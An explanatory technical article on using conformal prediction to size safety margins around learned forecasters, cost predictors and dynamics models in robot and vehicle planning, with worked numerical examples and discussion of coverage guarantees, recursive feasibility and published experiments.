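# Conformal prediction for safety margins around learned predictors in planning

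## What is a safety margin around a learned predictor, and how does conformal prediction size it?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a predictive model's past errors to bound its next error with a chosen probability. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed it from the late 1990s onwards. It works with any model, even a bad one, and assumes very little about the data. Both properties appeal to engineers who build robots and self-driving vehicles, because these machines increasingly plan using forecasts from neural networks, whose errors are hard to bound by analysing the network itself.

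A planner is an algorithm that chooses a system's future actions by minimising an objective subject to constraints. Its policy is the rule or sequence of actions it produces for the system to carry out. Many planners depend on a learned predictor, a model fitted to data that forecasts how other people and vehicles will move, how the system will respond to its controls, or what objective value a plan will achieve. A wrong forecast can make a dangerous plan look safe, so engineers add a safety margin by tightening the planner's constraints by some amount, so that errors up to that amount do no harm. Conformal prediction gives a rule for choosing this amount, which matters because too small a margin leads to collisions and too large a margin can leave a robot unable to move.

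### A vehicle, a pedestrian and a forecast

A vehicle approaches a crossing while a pedestrian walks towards the kerb. A neural network forecasts the pedestrian's next few seconds of movement from their recent positions. The vehicle must always stay a minimum distance from the pedestrian, say half a metre. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) studied a similar scene in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, with a simulated car at an intersection full of pedestrians. They used a long short-term memory network, a neural network built for sequences, as the predictor.

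The planner uses model predictive control. At each time step, the vehicle's computer takes the newest forecast and searches for the sequence of steering and braking commands that best meets its objective while respecting the constraint over the next few seconds. The vehicle carries out only the first command, then the computer plans again from the new state with a new forecast. Replanning helps because forecasts are less accurate further ahead. A vehicle that followed one plan from the start would have to leave room for the errors of its longest-range forecasts, and it could not react to anything it detected on the way.

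The pedestrian's future position is unknown, so the planner applies the half-metre constraint to the forecast position. Efficient plans often lie right at the edge of what the constraints allow, so the chosen path may pass exactly half a metre from the forecast position. An error of ten centimetres in the wrong direction would then break the constraint, and a point forecast doesn't indicate how likely such an error is. With a margin of q metres, the planner stays at least 0.5 + q metres from the forecast position, which keeps the real distance at least half a metre as long as the forecast is wrong by no more than q.

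A common way to choose q is to train the network to output a standard deviation with each forecast and to assume that the errors are Gaussian, meaning that they follow a bell curve. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that even unlimited data would not make such an estimate reliable if the errors have some other shape. For example, suppose that a pedestrian waits at the kerb in 85 of 100 similar scenes and walks three metres into the road in the other 15. The mean displacement is 0.45 metres and the standard deviation is about 1.07 metres. A Gaussian with those values puts 95% of its probability between 1.65 metres behind the kerb and 2.55 metres into the road. Every pedestrian who crosses ends up outside that interval, so it fails in 15% of scenes instead of the intended 5%.

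The bootstrap refits the model on many resampled copies of the data and uses the spread of the results to measure uncertainty, without assuming a bell curve. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) write in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that it is usually used to build a confidence interval for some property of the distribution, such as an average, and that its validity depends on regularity conditions. An interval for the average path of pedestrians differs from a region that will contain the next pedestrian. Vovk (2012) adds in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* that the bootstrap gives a decent estimate of a method's average error rate but a poor one of the error rate of the particular model trained on the data in hand.

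### The split conformal rule

The version of conformal prediction that nearly all planning research uses is split conformal prediction. For the pedestrian it runs as follows.

1. Divide the recorded scenes into two sets and train the network on one of them. The other is the calibration set, which holds n scenes that played no part in training.
2. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that measures how wrong a prediction was. Here it is the distance in metres between the forecast position two seconds ahead and the position the pedestrian actually reached.
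3. Compute the score for each of the n calibration scenes and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. Pick the permitted failure probability alpha, and compute k = ceil((n + 1)(1 − alpha)), where "ceil" means rounding up to a whole number. The k-th smallest score is the margin q.
5. In a new scene, draw a disc of radius q around the forecast position. The disc is the prediction region.

The coverage is the probability that the region contains the pedestrian's actual position, and the rule makes it at least 1 − alpha. The scores must come from scenes outside the training set because a network usually fits its training data too closely, so its errors there are smaller than its errors on a new pedestrian. Full conformal prediction, a variant without the split, uses all the data for both training and calibration. It requires retraining the model for every candidate position of the new pedestrian,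 which few planners have the computing time to do.

With n = 19 and alpha = 0.1, (n + 1)(1 − alpha) = 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the margin is the 18th smallest score. The sorted scores, which are errors in metres, might be 0.08, 0.11, 0.14, 0.17, 0.19, 0.22, 0.24, 0.27, 0.30, 0.33, 0.36, 0.40, 0.44, 0.49, 0.55, 0.62, 0.71, 0.84 and 1.37. The margin is then 0.84 metres, and the planner keeps 0.5 + 0.84 = 1.34 metres away from the forecast position.

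The margin would still be 0.84 metres if the largest error had been five metres instead of 1.37. Conformal prediction controls how often the error exceeds the margin, but not by how much. This matters when exceeding the margin by ten centimetres would result in a near miss but exceeding it by four metres would result in a collision.

The guarantee depends on the n + 1 in the formula. With 20 calibration scores and a 90% target, the conformal rule chooses the 19th smallest score, because ceil(21 × 0.9) = 19. An engineer who simply took the 90% point of the observed errors would choose the 18th smallest, which would cover a new case with a probability of only 18/21, or about 86%. The n + 1 corrects for the noise in estimating the true error rate from a finite calibration set.

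A small alpha needs a large calibration set. If k is larger than n, there is no k-th smallest score, and the rule sets the margin to infinity. This happens when (n + 1)(1 − alpha) > n, or equivalently when n < 1/alpha − 1. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a survey for control engineers, gives the same threshold as the minimum amount of data for a useful bound. The minimum is 9 scenes for alpha = 0.1, 19 for 0.05, 99 for 0.01 and 999 for 0.001. With fewer scenes the guarantee still holds, but only because a disc of infinite radius contains every pedestrian, and no plan can satisfy a constraint with that margin.

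### Why the rule works

The proof ranks the new scene's score among the n calibration scores, assuming for simplicity that no two scores are equal. If nothing distinguishes the new scene from the calibration scenes except that it came last, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the sorted list. The new score is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score exactly when it takes one of the first k places. This has probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − alpha because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − alpha). Ties can only raise this probability.

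In the example, the 19 calibration scores divide the number line into 20 gaps, and the next pedestrian's error is equally likely to fall into each. Eighteen of the gaps lie below 0.84 metres, so the coverage is 18/20, or exactly 90%. This result doesn't depend on the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the network, so a poor network still gets 90% coverage, but with a wide margin.

The argument requires the new score to be equally likely to take every rank among the n + 1 scores. Exchangeability ensures this. The n + 1 cases are exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite collection. Exchangeable cases need not be independent. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of two binary variables that take the values (0, 1) and (1, 0) with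 probability 3/8 each, and (0, 0) and (1, 1) with probability 1/8 each. Knowing one variable changes the odds for the other, but swapping them leaves the joint distribution the same.

Exchangeability is easy to lose. Successive video frames of a single walk are not exchangeable with a frame of a new pedestrian, so Lindemann and colleagues treat each complete recorded trajectory as one calibration case. Scores from summer streets are a poor guide to errors on winter ones. Less obviously, exchangeability fails when an engineer tries two networks on the calibration set, keeps the one with the smaller error, and then sets the margin from the same scores, because the choice favours a network that happens to do well on those scenes and takes no account of the new scene. It also fails when the vehicle's own driving changes how pedestrians walk. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025)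 studies this planner-induced shift.

When exchangeability holds and the scores have no ties, coverage is at most 1 − alpha + 1/(n + 1), so with 1,000 calibration scenes it exceeds the target by less than 0.1 percentage points. This bound doesn't limit the disc's size, so the disc may still be too wide to drive around. In that case, the remedy is a better network or a better score.

### What the 90% is an average over

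In the rank argument, the calibration scenes and the new scene are jointly random, so the 90% is an average over every calibration set an engineer might have collected and every scene that might follow. This average is called marginal coverage. Checking it by experiment requires a fresh calibration set for every test. Lindemann and colleagues did this in their survey, for a simulated robot that must reach two places it can locate only through noisy sensors. They set alpha to 0.05, for a target coverage of 0.95, and ran 500 tests at each calibration set size. Coverage was 0.963 with 100 calibration cases, 0.947 with 500 and 0.957 with 1,000. The 0.947 is consistent with the target, since 500 tests leave a standard error of about one percentage point.

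A real vehicle's makers calibrate it once, and every pedestrian it meets afterwards faces the same margin. The relevant number for those pedestrians is calibration-conditional coverage, which is the coverage given that one calibration set. It depends on which scenes happened to be recorded. If the 19 recorded scenes happened to be easy ones, the vehicle will use too small a margin at every later crossing.

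We can use ranks again to calculate the size of the effect. If the scenes are independent draws from one distribution and the scores have no ties, we can replace each score with the probability that a new score falls below it. The n calibration scores then become n independent draws from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and the coverage of the margin is the k-th smallest of these draws. This coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. Its mean is k/(n + 1), the marginal coverage from the rank argument.

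With n = 19 and alpha = 0.1, the distribution of true coverage is Beta(18, 2), which has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of about 0.066. True coverage has a 42% chance of falling below 90% and an 8% chance of falling below 80%. With n = 1,000, the distribution is Beta(901, 100), which has a standard deviation of about 0.0095. Coverage then typically lies between 0.88 and 0.92, so Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that about 1,000 calibration cases are enough for most purposes. The spread shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times the data.

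A larger margin can protect against an unlucky calibration set. The tolerated chance that the calibration set gives coverage below 1 − alpha is called beta. Vovk showed that the ordinary rule meets this tolerance if alpha is reduced by the square root of ln(1/beta)/(2n). For n = 1,000, alpha = 0.1 and beta = 0.01, the reduction is 0.048, and the margin moves from the 901st smallest score to the 949th. This formula is cautious. Solving for the level directly from the Beta distribution, as Angelopoulos and colleagues describe, gives roughly the 922nd. With only 19 scenes, even beta = 0.1 requires an infinite margin, because the largest of the 19 scores still has a 13.5% chance of covering less than 90% of new cases.

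This stronger guarantee needs independent scenes from one distribution. Exchangeability alone is not enough, because if the scenes are dependent, the quantiles of their calibration scores may not converge to the true quantiles, however many scenes there are. Lindemann and colleagues use marginal coverage throughout their survey and note that their algorithms also work with the stronger form. Binny and Dixit adopt a calibration-conditional guarantee because one dataset usually has to serve for all future predictions. That reasoning seems sound for a vehicle that its makers calibrate once and then sell.

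### Coverage in a particular scene

A more serious limit for safety is that the guarantee holds only on average over scenes, even when the calibration set is perfectly representative. Suppose that a pedestrian walks steadily in full view in 95% of scenes, and a child runs out from between parked cars in the other 5%. A margin that covers 94% of the steady walkers and only 14% of the children has an average coverage of 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.90, which meets a 90% guarantee. Vovk gives the example of a predictor whose error rate is 5% overall but 10% for men and 0% for women, and remarks that neither group would be happy with the 5% figure.

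This pattern follows from the rule, which sets one margin for all scenes. The hard scenes have the largest scores, which rank above the k-th place in the sorted list, so the exact size of those scores does not affect the margin. Collecting more data of the same kind does not help, since the hard scenes remain 5% of the total.

Ideally, a planner would have scene-conditional coverage, meaning coverage with a probability of at least 1 − alpha in each individual scene, given everything the predictor can observe about it. When the observations are continuous quantities such as speeds and positions, no method can provide this in a useful form without further assumptions. Vovk proved a version of this result, building on work by the statisticians Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the following argument. Suppose some method guaranteed 90% coverage in every scene, whatever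 the distribution of scenes. Let x be one exact scene and y any position, however far from the forecast, say 50 metres. Now suppose a second world matches the real one except that, with a tiny probability epsilon, scene x occurs and the pedestrian ends up at y. In that world, the method must include y in its region for scene x at least 90% of the time. But n calibration scenes from that world contain the added case with a probability of at most n × epsilon, so the data look almost the same in both worlds, and the method must include y almost as often in the real one. Because epsilon can be made as small as we like, the method must include y at least 90% of the time in the real world too.

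Since y could be any position, the region must contain each position on the map with at least 90% probability. The region therefore has infinite area at least 90% of the time. A method with this guarantee gives these useless regions even for well-behaved distributions of pedestrians.

Weaker guarantees are possible. An engineer can sort scenes into a few bins, such as daylight and darkness, and compute a separate margin from the scores in each. Coverage of at least 1 − alpha then holds within every bin, provided that the engineer fixed the bins before looking at the calibration scores. Each bin needs at least nine calibration scenes of its own for alpha = 0.1, and coverage in a bin with few scenes has the wide Beta spread of any small calibration set. Separate bins help with the child between parked cars only if someone made a bin for such cases and the sensors can tell when one applies.

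Another option is to divide each error by the network's estimate of its uncertainty in that scene. The margin then grows or shrinks with the estimated uncertainty. This often makes coverage more even across scenes, but the guarantee still holds only on average, and the margin around the child will be too small if the network makes a large error while its estimated uncertainty is low.

Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, examines what average coverage implies about coverage in individual scenes. For any distribution and any fraction delta, coverage is at least 1 − alpha/delta in all but a fraction delta of scenes. Otherwise, more than a fraction delta of scenes would have failure rates above alpha/delta, and those scenes alone would push the average failure rate above alpha. With alpha = 0.1 and delta = 0.2, at least 80% of scenes have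 coverage of 50% or better. With alpha = 0.01 and delta = 0.1, at least 90% of scenes have coverage of 90% or better, which is a strong reason to choose a small alpha when the data allow it.

Knowing how much coverage varies from scene to scene gives a sharper bound. Colombo estimated variances between 0.007 and 0.015 at alpha = 0.05 across four standard datasets, none of them about planning. At the same alpha, a variance of 0.01 would guarantee coverage of at least 65% in 90% of cases, compared with 50% under the simple bound. Neither bound guarantees any coverage for the rarest scenes. The simple bound allows zero coverage in a fraction alpha of scenes, which at alpha = 0.1 could include all of the 5% of crossings where a child runs out.

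## How does the margin enter a plan, and what does the guarantee then say?

The pedestrian example used one margin, for a forecast two seconds ahead. A real plan covers many moments, and the vehicle replans at each one, so the planner needs a margin for every moment and a probability that applies to the whole trip. Lindemann and colleagues worked out both in their study of the simulated car at an intersection, and many later planners extend their method.

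### The tightened constraint

In this construction, the planner controls a deterministic system x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), where x(t) is the system's state and u(t) is the command it receives. Y(t) gives the positions of the other agents. The system is safe if c(x(t), Y(t)) ≥ 0 at every step, where c is a function the engineer chooses. If a vehicle must stay at least half a metre from a pedestrian, c is the distance between them in metres, minus 0.5. With several pedestrians, c uses the distance to the nearest one.

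Because the planner has only the forecast position Ŷ, it needs a limit on how much c could change if the forecast is wrong. Lipschitz continuity provides one. The function c is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if moving the agents by a distance d changes c by at most L × d. If the forecast error is at most C, then

c(x, Y) ≥ c(x, Ŷ) − L × ‖Y − Ŷ‖ ≥ c(x, Ŷ) − L × C.

A planner that enforces c(x, Ŷ) ≥ L × C therefore ensures that c(x, Y) ≥ 0. For a distance, L is 1 by the triangle inequality, which gives the earlier rule of staying 0.5 + q metres from the forecast position. Squared distance would not work as c on an open plane, because it changes faster the further apart the two points are, so no single L applies everywhere.

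The inequality allows for the worst case, in which the pedestrian is closer to the vehicle than forecast by the full distance C. If the pedestrian leaves the prediction region on the side away from the vehicle, the safety constraint still holds. The planner will therefore usually break the constraint less often than the regions fail to contain the pedestrian.

At step t, the computer minimises its objective over sequences of commands, subject to the dynamics, the limits on commands and states, and the tightened constraint at each step from t + 1 to t + H, where H is the prediction horizon. A separate margin, C(τ|t), applies to the forecast for step τ that the predictor makes at step t. The engineer computes each margin before deployment by applying the quantile rule to the errors for that t and τ in n recorded trajectories. With several agents, the score can be the largest error among them,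 so that one margin covers them all.

### Covering every step at once

If twenty margins each hold with 95% probability, the probability that all of them hold may be lower than 95%. Lindemann and colleagues handle this with the union bound, under which the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. If each of T margins fails with probability at most alpha/T, the probability that any of them fails is at most alpha. This is true regardless of how the errors at different steps depend on each other.

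Dividing alpha by T increases the amount of calibration data needed. A finite margin at failure probability alpha/T requires n ≥ T/alpha − 1 calibration trajectories. With alpha = 0.05, the minimum is 19 for one step, 399 for 20 steps and 1,199 for 60. At each minimum, the margin is the largest error in the calibration set, so a single unusual trajectory can determine it.

### Planning once and planning repeatedly

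Lindemann and colleagues proved two theorems about this planner. The open-loop theorem covers a planner that solves the problem once, at time zero, with a horizon that extends to the end of the mission. The system then carries out the whole sequence of commands. With probability at least 1 − alpha, c(x(t), Y(t)) ≥ 0 at every step from 1 to T, provided that:

- the calibration trajectories and the new trajectory are independent draws from one distribution, and the predictor learned from separate data;
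- the system's commands and movements do not change the distribution of the agents' trajectories;
- the system moves exactly as f predicts, and c is Lipschitz continuous with a known constant L;
- the optimisation problem has a solution at time zero.

The closed-loop theorem covers model predictive control. It gives the same probability under the same conditions, except that the problem must have a solution at every step from 0 to T − 1.

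Both theorems assume that the agents ignore the system. Lindemann and colleagues argue that this is approximately true of a car that drives cautiously. The assumption fails whenever a pedestrian slows down or steps back because of the car, and the resulting distribution shift can invalidate the guaranteed probability.

The closed-loop proof uses only the one-step margins C(t+1|t). At each step the vehicle moves to the first state in its newest plan and discards the rest, so only the next-step constraint matters for the state it reaches, and the margins further ahead don't affect the probability. In their survey, Lindemann and colleagues note that the theorem would still hold if an engineer replaced each long-range margin with the smaller margin that will apply when that moment is one step away. A shorter horizon would also be allowed.

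Either change can leave the vehicle where the next planning problem has no solution. For example, a fast car whose planner covers only the next half second may satisfy every constraint now but be unable to brake in time at the next step. The long-range margins help because they make the planner slow down or turn early, which keeps later problems solvable.

The feasibility condition also means that the guaranteed fraction of safe trips can be lower than 1 − alpha. Suppose the planner fails to find a solution at some step in a fraction p of trips. The regions still hold in at least 1 − alpha of trips, so the fraction of trips that are both solvable throughout and safe is at least 1 − alpha − p. With alpha = 0.05 and p = 0.2, this lower bound is 75%. When the planner fails, the outcome depends on the emergency behaviour, which the theorem does not cover.

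### The two original experiments

The first experiment used ORCA, a crowd simulator in which pedestrians adjust their velocities to avoid each other. A robot had to reach a goal among three pedestrians in 20 steps of an eighth of a second. Lindemann and colleagues used 2,000 trajectories for training, 2,000 for calibration and 500 for testing, with alpha = 0.05, for a target of 95%. In 498 of the 500 test trajectories, or 99.6%, the pedestrians stayed within all 20 regions computed at time zero.

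The over-coverage comes from errors that cluster in the same trajectories. If misses at different steps were independent, 20 regions that each hold with probability 99.75% would all hold with probability 0.9975^20, or 95.1%, which is close to the 95% that the union bound guarantees. But a pedestrian who is far from the forecast at step 12 will probably still be far from it at steps 13 and 14. The union bound counts these misses as separate failures, although they all occur in one trajectory.

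This caution makes the robot travel farther or faster. The robot's objective was the sum of its squared speeds, which also served as a rough measure of distance travelled. Over the test trajectories, this sum averaged 414 for the open-loop planner and 367.1, or 11% less, for the closed-loop planner. The closed-loop planner could use the smaller regions that became available as the robot moved.

In the second experiment, a car crossed an intersection among four pedestrians in the driving simulator CARLA. Each drive lasted 30 seconds, with a new plan every half second and a horizon of five seconds. The open-loop planner had no solution over such a long mission. The closed-loop planner violated the safety constraint in one of 100 test runs, where five were permitted. If the true violation rate were 5%, there would be at most one violation in 100 runs only about 4% of the time, so the true rate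 was probably lower.

Lindemann and colleagues regard this result as confirming their closed-loop theorem. However, their planner departed from the theorem in several ways.

The CARLA experiment used T = 30 to calculate the margins, although the drive had 60 steps, because CARLA runs in real time and collecting data was slow. Each one-step margin could then fail with probability at most 0.05/30, so the union bound guarantees that all the margins hold with probability at least 90% over the whole drive, and 95% over only half of it. With T = 60, the 1,500 calibration trajectories would still have given finite margins, but each margin would have been the largest error in the calibration set instead of the second largest.

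They also used the smallest margin for each look-ahead throughout the drive, because the margins at different points were similar. This removes the formal guarantee, because a margin calibrated for one moment has no guaranteed coverage at another, and the smallest of many noisy estimates tends to be too small. Using the largest would have preserved the guarantee but left less space to drive in.

Finally, they added slack variables, which let the planner break a constraint in exchange for a penalty in the objective. The simulated car did not move exactly as the planner's simplified model predicted, and this could have made the problem unsolvable without slack. The planner can now always find a solution, but that solution may violate the tightened constraint, and the proof fails at any step where the planner uses slack on the next position. The mismatch between the car and the model separately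 weakens the guarantee, since the car could come closer to a pedestrian than planned even with a perfect forecast.

The one-step regions contained the pedestrians 99.985% of the time, above the calculated requirement of 99.83%, so the reused margins were evidently wide enough in this simulator. This is good evidence about this planner at this intersection, but it does not test the theorem. It also does not show how the planner would perform around pedestrians who react to the car, because the test trajectories came from the same recorded dataset as the calibration trajectories.

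### One score for the whole trajectory

The union bound is unnecessary if each trajectory has only one score, such as its largest forecast error over all steps. If this score is at most C, every error along the trajectory is at most C, so a single use of the quantile rule covers all the steps together. With alpha = 0.05, 19 calibration trajectories are then enough for a finite margin, however long the mission.

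The simple version makes the margin too wide at early steps. Errors usually grow with the look-ahead, so the largest error is nearly always at the last step. If typical errors are 10 centimetres at the first step and a metre at the last, the planner must keep a margin of about a metre at every step, including the one the robot is about to take.

*Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues, 2023) fixed this by weighting the steps. The score is the maximum of w(1)R(1), ..., w(T)R(T), where R(t) is the error at step t and w(t) is a positive weight. If C is the conformal quantile of this score, the margin at step t is C/w(t). In the example above, a first-step weight ten times the last-step weight gives margins of about 10 centimetres at the first step and a metre at the last.

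Tuning the weights on the calibration set would break exchangeability, just as choosing a network on it does. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore set aside some trajectories and choose weights that sum to one and minimise the 1 − alpha quantile of the score on those trajectories. Because the score takes a maximum, this optimisation needs binary variables and becomes slow for long horizons. They prove that a version without those variables reaches the same optimal value.

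In a test on simulated ORCA pedestrians over 20 steps, with a 95% target, the weighted score covered an average of 95.58% of whole trajectories and the union bound covered 99.45%. These averages are over 100 random splits of the data, with 50 trajectories used to choose the weights and 596 to calibrate. For forecasts of a simulated F-16's altitude over 25 steps, the weighted score covered 95.3% and the union bound covered 99.3%.

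The weighted regions were smaller in both cases, but the reduction was greater for the pedestrians. Cleaveland and colleagues attribute this to the longer tail of the pedestrian errors. The union bound over 20 steps sets each margin at the 99.75% point of the errors, which is far above the 95% point when the tail is long.

Choosing the weights well uses data that could otherwise go to calibration. In the jet experiment, increasing the number of trajectories used for the weights from 100 to 400 made the regions slightly smaller but raised the variance of coverage from 0.000059 to 0.00009. A cruder rule avoids the optimisation by dividing each step's error by the largest error at that step in the separate data. In their survey, Lindemann and colleagues tested both rules on ORCA pedestrians with a 95% coverage target. Each covered 94.6% of trajectories, while the union bound covered 99.4%. The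 optimised weights gave the smallest regions but took 0.083 seconds to compute, compared with 0.00016 for the cruder rule. Since the engineer computes the weights only once, before deployment, the extra time matters little unless the horizon is very long.

### When no plan satisfies the constraint

Smaller regions help, but they may still leave the robot no room. Suppose a pedestrian is forecast to be in the middle of a corridor three metres wide. If the robot must stay half a metre away, it has a free strip one metre wide on each side. Adding a margin of more than a metre leaves no free space on either side. When forecasts are so uncertain that every route looks dangerous, the robot stops, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Stopping isn't always safe either, because the constraint concerns distance, and a pedestrian who walks up to a stationary robot can still violate it.

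The margins grow quickly with the look-ahead. *Safe-Ballbot* (Vu and Nguyen, 2026) applied the construction to a simulated robot that balances on a ball, with a predictor that assumes each obstacle will keep its current velocity. At alpha = 0.1, the margin was 1.7 centimetres for the present position, 18 centimetres at one second and 61 centimetres at 2.5 seconds. The guarantee holds only for each step separately. The sum of 25 failure probabilities of 0.1 is 2.5, so the union bound gives no guarantee for the full horizon. Calibrating each step at alpha/25 would give one, but the margins would be even larger.

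Their planner also limits how fast the robot may approach an obstacle, by allowing a measure of clearance to fall by at most 20% per step. Because the region around the obstacle expands with each forecast step, this measure can fall by more than that even if the robot stays still. Vu and Nguyen use slack variables to keep the problem solvable, and if the solver still fails to converge, the robot continues with its previous plan. In 30 random crossing scenarios, adding the margins eliminated the collisions that occurred with the velocity forecast alone. In an endless run on a closed path, the margins reduced collisions but did not eliminate them.

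A planner is recursively feasible if a solution at the start implies a solution at every later step. Lindemann and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume this of their original planner when agents move little between steps, partly because the prediction region for a fixed future moment usually shrinks as that moment approaches. But the region also moves when the forecast changes, and even a small region in a new place can block a previously free route.

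Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas (2024), in *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees*, found a remedy for missions of fixed length. Their planner always plans to the end of the mission, so the horizon shrinks by one step each time it replans. It also stores every earlier region. For each future moment, the planned position needs to satisfy the tightened constraint only for the least restrictive region computed so far.

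This is safe because their calibration score is the largest normalised error over every pair of forecast time and target time, so with probability at least 1 − alpha, all the regions hold at once. The pedestrian is then inside every region for a given moment, and avoiding any one of them is enough. For 20 steps there are 210 such pairs. At their alpha of 0.1, a union bound over the pairs would need 2,099 calibration trajectories, while the single score needs at least nine, and they used 610.

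To prove feasibility, suppose the planner has a solution at time zero and the system carries out its first command. At time one, the rest of that plan still satisfies the constraints from time zero. New regions only add alternatives, so the plan remains allowed. The same argument applies at every later step, so the planner can always continue its previous plan, though it may find a better one.

In an experiment with a robot and three ORCA pedestrians, 973 of 1,000 test trajectories stayed within the new regions, compared with 984 for the original union-bound method, and both exceed the 90% target. A single calibrated score with no ties should give coverage close to 90%, so 97.3% is higher than the theory predicts, and Stamouli and colleagues do not explain the difference. They compared the two planners in detail on one trajectory. The original planner classified the target as safe at time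 zero but unsafe at step 2, and had no solution from then on. The new planner could reach the target throughout. This comparison shows that the original planner can lose feasibility, but one trajectory cannot show how often that happens.

The remedy does not extend to a robot that drives indefinitely with a fixed horizon. Each new plan then includes a moment that no earlier plan covered, when an agent may be in the way. In their survey, Lindemann and colleagues call a full solution an open problem. *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) proves recursive feasibility for an easier case, in which the uncertainty comes from disturbances to the system itself. The margins there do not depend on new forecasts of other agents, so the planner can reuse its old plan and add one final command from a backup controller. *HumanHalo* (2025), which covers drones flying among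 people and does not use conformal prediction, assumes recursive feasibility. In its experiments, the planning problem stayed solvable in all runs under nominal conditions.

### A margin in a safety filter

Many robots use a controller trained by reinforcement learning instead of a planner that solves an optimisation problem with explicit constraints. The controller is a neural network that learns by trial and error to choose commands that earn a high reward. Conformal margins can still help if they are used in a safety filter, a separate component that corrects the controller's commands. The related work in *KEPT* (2026), a study of robots navigating enclosed spaces with poor sensing, includes such filters and other uses of conformal regions, such as enlarging the obstacles on a map.

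*Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments* (Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann, 2023) adds a filter of this kind to an existing collision-avoidance controller, GA3C-CADRL. At each step, a predictor forecasts the other agents' next seven positions, a tenth of a second apart, and the computer simulates what the controller would do over the same period. The filter, a second neural network, takes the forecasts, the simulated path and the conformal margins, and outputs seven commands, of which the robot carries out only the first. It is trained to stay close to the controller's intended path while keeping at least 0.5 + C metres from each forecast position, where C is the conformal margin. An engineer can therefore add the filter without retraining the controller.

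In 1,000 simulated runs with four other agents, the filter reduced collisions from 49 to 10 and timeouts from 14 to 8. The mean time to reach the goal rose from 7.5 to 8.3 seconds. Another filter, trained for a more cautious controller based on the ORCA avoidance rule, reduced timeouts from 27 to 15 and collisions from 3 to 2, so a margin does not always make a robot more hesitant. A version with Gaussian uncertainty estimates instead of conformal margins averaged 10.1 seconds to reach the goal, because it kept the robot further from the other agents than necessary.

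The guarantee is weaker than for a planner that solves the constrained problem at each step. Strawn and colleagues replaced the distance constraint with a penalty during training, so the trained filter can still output a command that violates the constraint. They state that the probability holds only if the filter achieves its objective. The collision rate with four agents was 1%, equal to their alpha of 0.01, but this agreement does not follow from the conformal calculation.

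Their calibration settings are also inconsistent. They describe dividing alpha by a mission length of 80 steps, which would require at least 7,999 calibration trajectories for a finite margin. They collected only 1,000, so the quantile rule would give an infinite margin, but their plots show finite ones. Dividing alpha by the seven forecast steps would require only 699 trajectories, but the guarantee would then cover a single forecast instead of the whole eight-second run.

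The other agents in this simulator also steer to avoid collisions, so they may react to the robot. To check whether this affected the forecasts, Strawn and colleagues grouped test trajectories by the closest distance between any two agents and compared the forecast errors. The errors looked nearly the same in all groups below 3.5 metres and slightly different above that distance, where there were fewer trajectories. This suggests that forecasts do not get much worse in close encounters, but isolating the robot's influence would require comparing the same agents' errors under different controllers.

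## How are margins set around learned costs and learned dynamics models?

The margins discussed so far allow for errors in forecasts of other agents' positions. A planner may also rely on a network that predicts one number for each plan, such as the energy a drone will use, or on a learned model of how its own system moves. Conformal prediction can also set margins for errors in these predictions. In their survey, Lindemann and colleagues stress that the method's strength is the engineer's freedom to choose any suitable score.

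### A one-sided margin for a predicted cost

Suppose a delivery drone can use at most 100 watt-hours on a flight, and a network predicts the energy use of each candidate route. An overestimate may make the planner reject a route the drone could have flown, but only an underestimate can bring the drone down. The score is therefore the actual energy use minus the predicted use, with its sign kept. If q is the k-th smallest score, with k set by the usual rule, then with probability at least 1 − alpha a new flight uses at most the predicted energy plus q. The planner accepts a route only if its predicted energy use plus q is at most 100 watt-hours.

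For example, 19 calibration flights might have scores of −12, −9, −7, −6, −5, −4, −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 14 watt-hours. With alpha = 0.1, the margin is the 18th smallest score, which is 8, so the planner may choose any route with a predicted cost of up to 100 − 8 = 92 watt-hours. If the engineer had used the absolute error instead, the two large overestimates (−12 and −9) would have raised the 18th smallest value to 12, and the planner would have to reject every route with a predicted cost above 88.

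A one-sided margin can be negative. If the network's predictions were all 15 watt-hours higher, q would be −7, and the planner could accept a predicted cost of 107.

The guarantee covers flights whose routes are chosen the same way as the calibration routes. If a human dispatcher chose those 19 routes, the margin reflects the network's errors on routes a dispatcher would choose. A planner that searches thousands of routes for the lowest predicted cost will tend to find ones whose cost the network underestimates.

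### Scoring the constraint instead of the position

The same idea can shrink the margin around a pedestrian. The tightened constraint in the previous section assumes that the whole forecast error points towards the vehicle. An engineer can instead score the error in the constraint value, c(x, Ŷ) − c(x, Y), which is the amount by which the forecast overstated the clearance. By Lipschitz continuity, this score is at most L times the position error, so on the same calibration cases its quantile is at most L times the position quantile, and often much less.

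A worked example in *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Sheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) shows that an error in predicted position can be much larger than the clearance it removes. The paper plans for a robot among pedestrians and scores positions. The forecast puts a pedestrian 5.75 units from the robot, the required distance is 2, and the margin is 0.736. The pedestrian is walking almost at right angles to the line between them, so an error of the full 0.736 along the walking direction would reduce the clearance by only about 0.04.

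The difference is less extreme when errors point in random directions. If the errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 40 centimetres along each axis, and the vehicle is far away compared with their size, the 90th percentile of the position error is 86 centimetres, while that of the error towards the vehicle is 51 centimetres.

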